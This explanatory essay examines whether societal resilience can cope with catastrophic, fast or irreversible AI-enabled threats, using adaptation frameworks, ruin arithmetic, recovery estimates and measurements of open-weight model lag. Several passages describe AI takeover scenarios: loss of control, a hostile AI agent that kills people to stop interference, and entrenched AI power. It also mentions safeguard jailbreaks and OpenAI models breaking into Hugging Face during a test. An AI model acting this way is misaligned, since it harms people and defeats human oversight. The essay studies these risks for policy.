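# Can resilience cope with catastrophic, fast or irreversible AI-enabled threats?

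## What resilience to AI means and what it takes for granted

Resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's capacity to withstand and limit harms that AI systems contribute to, and to recover its essential functions. A hospital whose generators keep running through a cyberattack on the power grid has some of this capacity. So does a health service that can trace and isolate the carriers of a new disease. Prevention covers measures that stop a harmful event from starting, including limits on building or releasing a technology.

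Interest in resilience has grown because many researchers and officials expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread despite restrictions. If they are right, people will need ways to live with those capabilities. Resilience has a long record with storms, car crashes and fraud, where people suffer a loss, learn from it and do better next time. It is harder to say whether it can also cope with harms that are catastrophic, very fast or irreversible, and the answer depends largely on what the approach assumes.

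### Limiting AI systems or adapting to them

Governments and companies can change which AI systems exist and who gets to use them. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or sell access only to customers it has checked. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call such steps capability-modifying interventions. They argue that society also needs adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread. Someone planning an adaptation therefore treats the capability and the number of people who have it as fixed, and works on everything else. Climate policy has the same split between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

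Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm through a chain of events to find where adaptation can act. Developers build a capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence reduces the initial harm if the use happens anyway, and remedy reduces the wider impact if the defence fails.

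Their running example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email tailored to one victim to steal a password or get into a company's files. An AI system that can write such emails by the thousand makes the fraud cheap. Avoidance here means enforcing laws against the fraud, or making staff names and contact details harder to find. Defence means making the emails fail once they arrive, through spam filters, staff training, and rules that let only a few employees open the most sensitive files. Remedy comes after the password has been stolen. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that presents the framework to general readers, gives the example of insurance or a compensation scheme that returns some or all of the victim's money.

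Avoidance is a slightly awkward fit in this scheme. A law that deters fraudsters is an adaptation because it leaves the AI system alone, but it also prevents the fraud. A claim that resilience can or cannot handle a threat therefore depends on whether the writer counts avoidance as resilience. Defence and remedy are more clearly part of resilience, and they are the only options left once an attack is under way.

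Bernardi and colleagues use the word resilience for the capacity behind all three. They call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into effect and checking whether they work. This cycle can be slow. Countries took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. The general-reader essay emphasizes the success of road safety. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. But deaths had climbed along with traffic for a long time before that.

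### An idea from technology law

Resilience was used in governing other technologies before the current debate about AI. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, a law-review article on emerging technologies, define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change under stress, but it keeps its core values and functions. In their example, a storm hits a local electricity network. The network is more resilient if fewer households lose power, or if the company reconnects them sooner.

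Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other governance tools. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance and reduces them to an acceptable level. Precaution holds a technology back until its makers have shown it to be safe. Liability makes those responsible pay for damage afterwards. Resilience, like liability, acts mainly after something has gone wrong, but planners have to prepare for it beforehand. It lets the technology go ahead in the meantime. The argument for it is that nobody can list the risks of a new technology in advance, so people have to discover them by trial and error, with protection ready for the trials that go badly.

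They add an exception in brackets: the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They give research that makes influenza viruses more contagious or more deadly as an example of a field suited to precaution, and AI as an example of one suited to resilience. They knew of the fear that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity, but judged such risks too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits.

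Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, adopt the definition and put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They add a distinction between shocks and harms. The theft or sudden release of a powerful model is a shock, but it need not hurt anybody. In their account, resilience means making shocks less likely to lead to harm and making any harm less severe. They are confident in this approach partly because they expect AI to change the economy and society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adjust.

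### Why restriction lost ground

The main rival to this approach is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands by restricting access to models, chips or knowledge. Examples include export controls on chips and licences for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments cannot enforce this for long, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. According to Bernardi and colleagues, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

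Restrictions on finished models can also fail. Users find prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and people who hold a copy of the model can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Many developers now deliberately publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, stresses that such a release is irreversible. Removing a model from a website does not delete the copies that people have already saved.

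The lag between these public models and the restricted ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model in October matched the closed models of about half a year earlier. An earlier analysis by the UK government's AI institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

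Companies still restrict their strongest systems. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported in November that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to a small number of approved customers because it feared the model could be misused. Based on the figures above, this kind of restriction gives defenders some extra months, but not years. Researchers call this period an adaptation buffer.

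Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation makes a society more brittle. If thousands of applications depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. And a country that has relied on secrecy has little to fall back on once a model leaks. They acknowledge that some of the policies they favour, such as encouraging open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone ever built one. So the two strategies can conflict, and researchers disagree about the limits of resilience.

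A milder argument for resilience is that it can cover what other rules miss. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes capability gains that come from outside the model, for instance when somebody combines it with sensitive biological data. A rule about models may not catch this, but a check on the physical supply chain still can. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen their orders.

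### How international assessments treat it now

Both of the large international assessments of 2026 treat resilience as a separate topic. The *International AI Safety Report* describes it as an extra layer of protection for cases where technical safeguards fail, and groups resilience measures by function. A company facing a cyberattack can resist by requiring more than a password to log in, absorb the damage by isolating infected machines, recover from offline backups, and afterwards adapt, for example by reporting the incident so that others learn from it. For a biological attack, the measures range from screening DNA orders, through contact tracing and quarantine, to stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics and strengthening international rules.

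The experts describe the evidence as sparse. Most of the measures come from experience with older dangers, and hardly anyone has tested them against AI-enabled ones. Funding is also uneven. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, while the UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million. By comparison, pledges for a single data-centre project, Stargate, total $500 billion over four years.

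The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control of systems in use. Resilience was added because growing numbers of incidents had shown that efforts to prevent harm were insufficient. The agenda also warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. That warning bears on the older argument from technology law, in which Marchant and Stevens placed AI under resilience because its gravest risks looked distant, and dangerous virus research under precaution because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. If AI systems can help somebody build a biological weapon, their reason for putting virus research under precaution may apply to AI too.

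### Causes and degrees of harm

AI-enabled threats include misuse, accidents and loss of control. Someone may use an AI system to cause harm deliberately (misuse), or use it in a way that has a worrying chance of causing harm that nobody intends (an accident). Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Bernardi and colleagues point out that there may then be no user. They also describe a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to do better, until people can no longer oversee the results.

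The cause of the harm affects how well deterrence and repair can work. The threat of prison may deter a criminal but has no effect on a software fault. A criminal might also study the repair and look for a way round it, which a software fault won't do. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be nobody to deter, and the system may keep acting against the repair.

Harms also differ enormously in size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A global catastrophe does severe damage to people or civilization across the world, whether or not recovery follows. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, with a death toll around a hundred thousand times OpenAI's threshold. An existential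 catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The pandemic would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt what they had lost, because the loss would not be permanent.

### Six conditions

Resilience depends on learning from failure, and Bengio and colleagues write in the *Singapore Consensus* that this work benefits from repeated attempts but offers few chances to make them. A strategy of withstanding, limiting and recovering from harm relies on six conditions.

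1. The first failure is one that society can survive. Trial and error works only if enough people and institutions are left after the error to apply the lesson. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accordingly describes one aim of resilience as keeping incidents below the level at which managing them becomes impossible.

2. The response is faster than the harm. Responders need time to understand what is happening, agree on a measure and carry it out. If the damage is complete before they finish, even an excellent measure comes too late.

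3. Somebody sees the harm in time. Responders act on signs such as sick patients, failing machines or odd payments, and those signs have to appear while the available measures can still work. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's part in a harm is often indirect, which makes it harder to trace than the damage from smoking.

4. Incidents do not exceed capacity. Hospital beds, repair crews and security analysts are limited in number, and a plan that works for one emergency may fail for twenty at once. Extra staff and supplies help only if someone can bring them in quickly enough.

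5. The means of recovery stay intact. A company restores its files from a backup, and a city restarts its hospitals with the help of power, transport and people who turn up for work. Recovery plans usually assume that whatever caused the damage has spared these things.

6. Defence is affordable. The offence-defence balance compares what it costs an attacker to achieve a given aim with what it costs the defender to stop it. Defenders may have to protect many targets for many years, so a measure that works in a trial can still cost more than a society is able or willing to pay.

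## Failures that cannot be undone

Road safety improved because people learned from crashes. Each crash killed only a few people, so investigators, carmakers and legislators could find the cause and change the cars or the law. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a failure must be local for others to learn from it and improve, because a global failure leaves nobody to use the information.

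They call the second kind of outcome ruin, a term from the mathematics of insurance. A gambler who has lost everything cannot keep betting, no matter how much he learned from the last bet. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process can enter it but never leave. People often prepare for a disaster only after they have suffered one, which can work for floods but not for ruin, because the evidence comes too late to help.

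A failure can be irrecoverable even if people survive it and understand exactly what went wrong, because they may lack the means to repair the damage. People can sometimes learn beforehand from near misses, such as a leak that infects three laboratory workers and spreads no further, but this helps only if the small accidents come first and resemble the large one.

### Small risks taken many times

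If an irrecoverable event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% raises that chance to about 61%. In general, with a constant yearly risk *q*, the chance of avoiding the event for *T* years is (1 − *q*)^*T*.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
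| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Halving the yearly risk of an irreversible disaster roughly doubles the expected time before it happens. The risk still builds up over time, so two centuries at 0.5% a year are about as dangerous as one century at 1%. A society that faced a recoverable disaster at 1% a year would expect about one per century, and could come out of each one better prepared.

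By the same arithmetic, a past without ruin is weak evidence of safety. A society with a 1% yearly risk of ruin has a 61% chance of avoiding it for fifty years. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on such a record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived.

They also conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because even a risk of one in ten thousand will end in ruin if people take it often enough. At that level, the chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures. The conclusion depends on the risk staying constant or falling too slowly. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of never suffering the event is about 82%. So people can survive a temporary danger that would eventually be fatal if it were permanent.

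Many resilience measures reduce the damage a disaster does but not its probability in a given year. Whether this helps depends on where the point of no return lies. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which survives countless small earthquakes but breaks in one large one. If an earthquake is four times as strong as the cup can bear, halving its strength still leaves a broken cup. Similarly, if a disaster stops all harvests for ten years and people have food for two, they will still starve in the third year even if a programme halves the interruption to five.

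Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so reducing damage will often improve the chance of not crossing it. But a planner who counts only the average damage avoided can devote a lot of resources to reductions that don't change the final outcome.

### Three layers between a disaster and extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate the places where people can stop a threat. They write the chance that a given threat causes human extinction by some date as

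*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents long-term recovery. Prevention lowers *c*. Response, such as containing an epidemic, lowers *g*. They reserve the word resilience for whatever lowers *e*, such as food stores and isolated refuges. In the broader sense common in AI policy, response counts as resilience too.

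If a threat has *c* = 20%, *g* = 10% and *e* = 1%, the chance of extinction is their product, one in 5,000. Halving any one of the three halves that chance, to one in 10,000. But cutting one percentage point from *c* lowers the chance by a twentieth, cutting one from *g* lowers it by a tenth, and cutting one from *e* removes the risk entirely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve most often with the money they have.

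A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, so they would spend little on reducing *g*, the chance of it becoming global, and more on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, they recommend paying for all three, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out.

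The most worrying threats have a realistic chance of getting through every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give five examples.

| Threat | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Terrorists release it on purpose | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they live |
| Asteroid strike | It has a natural cause | The damage is global from the start | Dust stops crops growing for years |
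| Nuclear war by mistake | A warning system gives a false alarm | A few decisions set off whole arsenals | A nuclear winter ruins harvests |
| Nuclear war by escalation | A conventional proxy war gets worse | A few decisions set off whole arsenals | Civilization never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| Hostile AI agent | A system learns unexpectedly fast | One technical advance greatly increases its power | It kills people to stop them interfering |

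The last column affects which preparations could work. A submarine crew or the people on a remote island might escape a pandemic because nobody carries the disease there, but an agent that wants no survivors can look for them. If a threat's *g* and *e* are both close to 100%, then *p* is nearly equal to *c*, and only prevention can reduce *p* much.

The formula leaves out effects between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, may slow both its spread and research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction. Halving *c* would prevent deaths in smaller catastrophes, while halving *e* would come too late to prevent most of them, so the two are equally good only for someone who cares about nothing but extinction.

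Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that such figures can mislead in another way. Suppose 100 catastrophes are equally likely, and ten of them would be irrecoverable. A programme prevents 60 of the recoverable ones and two of the irrecoverable ones. Eight of the remaining 38 would be irrecoverable, so the irrecoverable share has risen from 10% to 21%, even though the total danger has fallen. Anyone who judged the programme by how well society recovers from the remaining catastrophes would wrongly call it a failure.

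### What people lose and what they might get back

Every loss is irreversible in one sense. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversibility usually mean something narrower. They may want to keep future choices open while little is known, or they may worry about losing something irreplaceable, such as a species.

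How long a loss has lasted does not show whether it is permanent. If a society has not recovered by some date, Sienicki and Sienicki would report only that. To call the loss irreversible, someone has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains, and that explanation differs from case to case.

**Extinction** means that everyone alive dies and nobody is born afterwards. Not even partial recovery is possible, so any protection has to work before the last people die.

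In a **collapse without recovery**, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. Survivors might partially recover, farming, trading and governing towns for thousands of years without regaining industry or medicine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry that such a society would eventually die out in a disaster that an advanced one could have avoided.

When an organism that reproduces itself is released, people lose an environment free of it. Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified plants can cross with wild ones until nobody can separate the two. People have sometimes reversed such a spread. The world eradicated smallpox by 1980, nearly two centuries after the first vaccine, and it helped that the virus had no animal host. An organism that lives in soil or in many wild species would be much harder to remove. Some scientists fear that mirror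 bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, might live this way. Even then, people might be able to protect particular places or crops.

**Published model weights.** The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses control over who uses it. Defenders can still reduce the harm by fixing the software flaws that attackers find with the model's help, or by tightening checks on the materials they buy with its guidance. This is the mildest of the five cases, unless someone uses the model to cause one of the others.

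**Entrenched power.** Sienicki and Sienicki describe a world in which people might be healthy and rich, but humanity has permanently lost any real influence over where civilization is heading. This could happen through a seizure of power or through the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. The loss is reversible as long as some institution can still revise the arrangement. Because the gradual route need not include a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the total chance of an existential outcome as the chance of one that follows a catastrophe plus the chance of one that happens without a catastrophe. A society could be excellent at disaster recovery and still have no protection against the second kind.

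### Whether civilization would recover from a collapse

One reason for optimism is that the species needs few people to survive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000. She thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely after a disaster that killed half of humanity and left buildings and climate intact. She calls it fairly unlikely even if the disaster killed 99.99% of people, badly damaged infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate, because 800,000 people would remain. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

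In Rodriguez's account, survivors would first live on what was left in shops and stores. After the milder disaster, this would give them between one and ten years to learn to feed themselves. Supplies alone may not be enough. More than 100 well-equipped explorers on the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, many of whom already have the skills they would need.

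Her main argument is that scattered groups would survive or die out independently of each other. If eight million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance, it is 45%. She thinks 99% is far too high for a group of 100,000.

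The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', and Rodriguez says she would be underestimating the danger if it were not. That assumption fits a drought in one valley well, but not a disease that persists everywhere or an enemy that hunts for survivors. Her optimism therefore carries over poorly to the AI-enabled threats that are hardest to survive.

People could also survive a catastrophe but fail to rebuild. In a separate draft, Rodriguez considers survivors who have fallen back to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several regions once the climate settled after the last ice age, so she expects people would invent it again. It is harder to tell whether they would industrialize again, because industrialization has happened only once, and historians disagree about whether Roman Italy or Song China came close. Survivors would have fewer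 easily reached resources than their ancestors did, but they would have books, scrap metal and engines to take apart.

Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one, and puts the chance of success between 97% and 99.99%. She bases these odds on the likelihood of a natural extinction before recovery. They leave out the possibility that people survive for a very long time but never industrialize. Rodriguez warns that the draft is incomplete and partly wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

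Others have reached similar or more hopeful conclusions. Ladish (2020) expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of centuries, with governments doing most of the rebuilding. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield summarized his book chapter, which finds both unrecoverable collapse and extinction through collapse unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the question as open. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues against treating recovery as a single event, since a rebuilt civilization can collapse again. 80,000 Hours leans towards optimism in *Civilisation resilience* but admits that there has been very little research.

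The likelihood of recovering from collapse affects where money should go. As *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* explains, people who think recovery is very likely tend to prioritize preventing extinction or a permanent dystopia, while those who doubt it want to prevent collapse or prepare for it. Preparation can also change the odds. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and rebuild, and treats the share of capacity that survives and the delay before rebuilding as things people can improve in advance. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic, which holds over a million seed samples, is one attempt to do this, and stored instructions for basic farming, medicine and power generation would be another.

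### The ruin argument and its critics

Taleb and colleagues base a policy on the idea of ruin. They argue that nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe, global harm without near-certainty that it is safe, and that those who propose it should have to supply the proof. They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They include genetically modified crops, because the plants spread, but exclude small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local and engineers have studied them thoroughly.

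They support the policy with the arithmetic of repeated exposure and with the claim that ruin does infinite harm. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin lasts for ever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the finite benefits of a technology can never outweigh it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains and losses by their probabilities, therefore stops working.

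Treating ruin as an infinite loss is the weakest step in the argument. If it were right, a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin would be exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's 2015 blog post on the paper pointed out that ruin ends the chance of future gains, which is a very large but finite loss. Ordinary analysis can handle such a loss. The arithmetic of repeated exposure does not depend on the loss being infinite.

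Other readers objected that something terrible could always happen. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment, went to court to stop it in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this objection with the example of the Loch Ness monster. Nobody can prove that the monster doesn't exist, but it could only harm people in one lake, so the principle does not apply. This reasoning excludes local dangers, but it does not exclude any far-fetched story about a global one.

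Sorting those stories takes knowledge of the subject, and Taleb and colleagues are less convincing on this point. They argue that biologists have no special authority on the risk of modified crops, just as you don't need a carpenter to work out the odds at roulette. A reader replied that a carpenter could help you find out whether the wheel is fair. Gelman sympathized with Taleb's view but was wary of arguments about who bears the burden of proof. He thought the useful part was the distinction between car crashes, which kill people separately, and asteroids or world wars, which kill them together.

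Precaution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2003) calls the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing also carries risks and so the principle forbids it too. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* he adds that in some decisions every option involves irreversible harm. Taleb's own paper discusses an example, golden rice, which is modified to supply vitamin A to malnourished people. If a child dies for lack of the vitamin, that harm is irreversible. Taleb and colleagues reply that there are other ways to supply the vitamin, and that accepting a risk of ruin to relieve hunger is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

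The reply is somewhat persuasive when waiting does local harm and acting creates a global risk. It fails when waiting also carries a risk of ruin. Suppose humanity already faces a 0.5% yearly risk of ruin from other causes, and a new technology would halve that risk but add a one-off 2% risk of ruin. The chance of getting through the century is 61% if humanity bans the technology and 76% if it adopts it, so a person who cared only about avoiding ruin should choose the technology. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the comparison shows that the ruin argument favours whichever option has the lowest total risk of ruin, which will often, but not necessarily, be restraint.

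Finally, forecasts of ruin may underestimate how people react once harm begins. *Always Account for Adaptation* describes how its author was convinced in early March 2020 that Western countries would fail to respond to Covid-19. Within weeks most had responded, many of them aggressively, and hospitals mostly coped. The essay predicts something similar with AI. For example, most people have poor computer security because attacks have rarely hurt them, so they can still make easy improvements when attacks get worse.

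This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes people won't change their behaviour. But it concerns harms that start small, are visible from the start and leave time to react. The essay allows that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities were secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden. Covid-19 met none of those conditions by March 2020. It also killed only a small share of the people it infected, so a late and clumsy response could still save many lives.

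## Harm that spreads faster than the response

How late a response can come and still do some good depends on how fast the harm is growing. Suppose a harm starts at size *N*₀ and doubles every *d* days. After *t* days its size is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If harm doubles every *d* days and the response takes *R* days to have any effect, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) in the meantime, and every extra week of delay multiplies it by another 2^(7/*d*).

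The table compares two responses to a hypothetical malicious program that has infected 100 computers, one that takes effect after three weeks and one that takes effect a week later.

| Doubling time | Infected after three weeks | Infected after four weeks | Effect of the lost week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 283 | 400 | 1.4 times as many |
| 7 days | 800 | 1,600 | 2 times as many |
| 3.5 days | 6,400 | 25,600 | 4 times as many |
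| 2 days | about 145,000 | about 1.6 million | 11 times as many |

The formula also gives the time left before the harm reaches a size *K* that responders can no longer handle, which is *d* × log₂(*K*/*N*₀). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, the program needs about five weeks to get from 100 computers to 100,000. Halving the speed of growth would give responders another five weeks, while halving the number of computers infected at the start would give them only another 3.5 days.

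Real growth eventually slows, because the program runs out of vulnerable computers or people change their behaviour. The model also covers only harms that spread. If an attack shuts down a whole power grid at once, there is no growth to interrupt, and responders depend on what they prepared beforehand. How well people cope with dangerous AI capabilities therefore depends a lot on how much time they get to prepare.

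### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner measures the adaptation buffer from when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming to when it becomes widely available.

Toner expects it to end sooner or later because, once one developer has reached a given level of capability, others can match it with less and less computing power. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Training the best model in the world, by contrast, costs more every year, so a government can watch the most advanced developers by looking for a few enormous computing clusters. Toner compares the falling computing requirement to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by guarding the enrichment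 plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for some months or years, which delays the spread of a capability. Toner supports this as a temporary measure. Forecasters can also lengthen the buffer by spotting the capability earlier. For example, some companies run trials to measure how much their models help novices with biological weapons, and a worrying result can prompt people to start preparing before any public model has the same skill.

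Some people have told Toner that defenders don't need a buffer, because they can always use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases. A better model can find a flaw in a hospital's software sooner, but the hospital still has to install the patch.

Toner admits that the strategy may fail if AI advances very fast. If society had to deal with several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". A buffer can also disappear without warning. If somebody discovers a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking, everyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can use the technique at once. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems outside human control, because people have no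 experience with that problem.

### How long the buffer lasts

The best measurements concern cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. These two results give the lag of four to seven months that Semafor reported, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025.

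AISI regards the network simulation as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also lack the active defenders a real attacker might meet. The lag may no longer be shrinking, since Lee and Barry's estimate for October was six to seven months. By both estimates, defenders have well under a year.

AISI's price comparison supports Toner's point about falling costs. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

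How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, the share still exposed after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/3), or about 31% after five months.

| Time to repair half the systems | Exposed after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
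| 3 months | 40% | 31% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 45% | 31% |

At the three-month rate, a buffer of six to ten months leaves between 10% and 25% of systems exposed, and a buffer of four to seven months leaves between 20% and 40%. The true figures are probably worse for defenders, because well-run organisations repair their systems first and the repair rate then falls. Attackers can also search for the neglected systems that remain.

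The most advanced models also keep improving during the buffer. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been eight months. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, though mostly for general software tasks.

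At AISI's rate, the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month buffer, though this does not mean that the harm doubles too. When defenders finish preparing for one level of skill, part of the buffer for the next level will already have passed.

### A model held back for defenders

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release while so much software was full of flaws. In April 2026 it deliberately created a buffer by giving a group of technology and security firms access to a preview version instead, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The firms would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had anything comparable.

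The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the decision to restrict Mythos in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and he thought the industry needed time to prepare. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, that time ended between August and November. AISI warned, however, that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

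The firms made good use of the time to search for flaws. According to a review by Aspen Digital, Mythos and other new models made this search faster and more productive, but organisations did not speed up their repairs to match. In the race model, finding flaws sooner shortens only the first part of the delay *R*. If writing and installing the repairs takes as long as before, most of the delay remains, and the backlog of unfixed flaws grows.

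Critics also doubted that anyone could choose the right defenders. The think tank ORF Middle East pointed out that only a few hundred approved organisations had access to the most capable American models for cyber work, and that nobody drawing up such a list can foresee who will be attacked next. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the data-sharing platform Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Lawfare agreed with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it was no longer possible to keep powerful offensive skills from malicious actors, because open-weight models were already very useful for attacks.

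These objections show that the buffer was short and its benefits uneven, but not that a general release in April would have been better. A general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, when defenders had repaired even less.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more public test came in October, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites, repaired two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI and called them PHP2Shell.

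The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the slow start of the response to one flaw, which a developer first saw signs of in 2024. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

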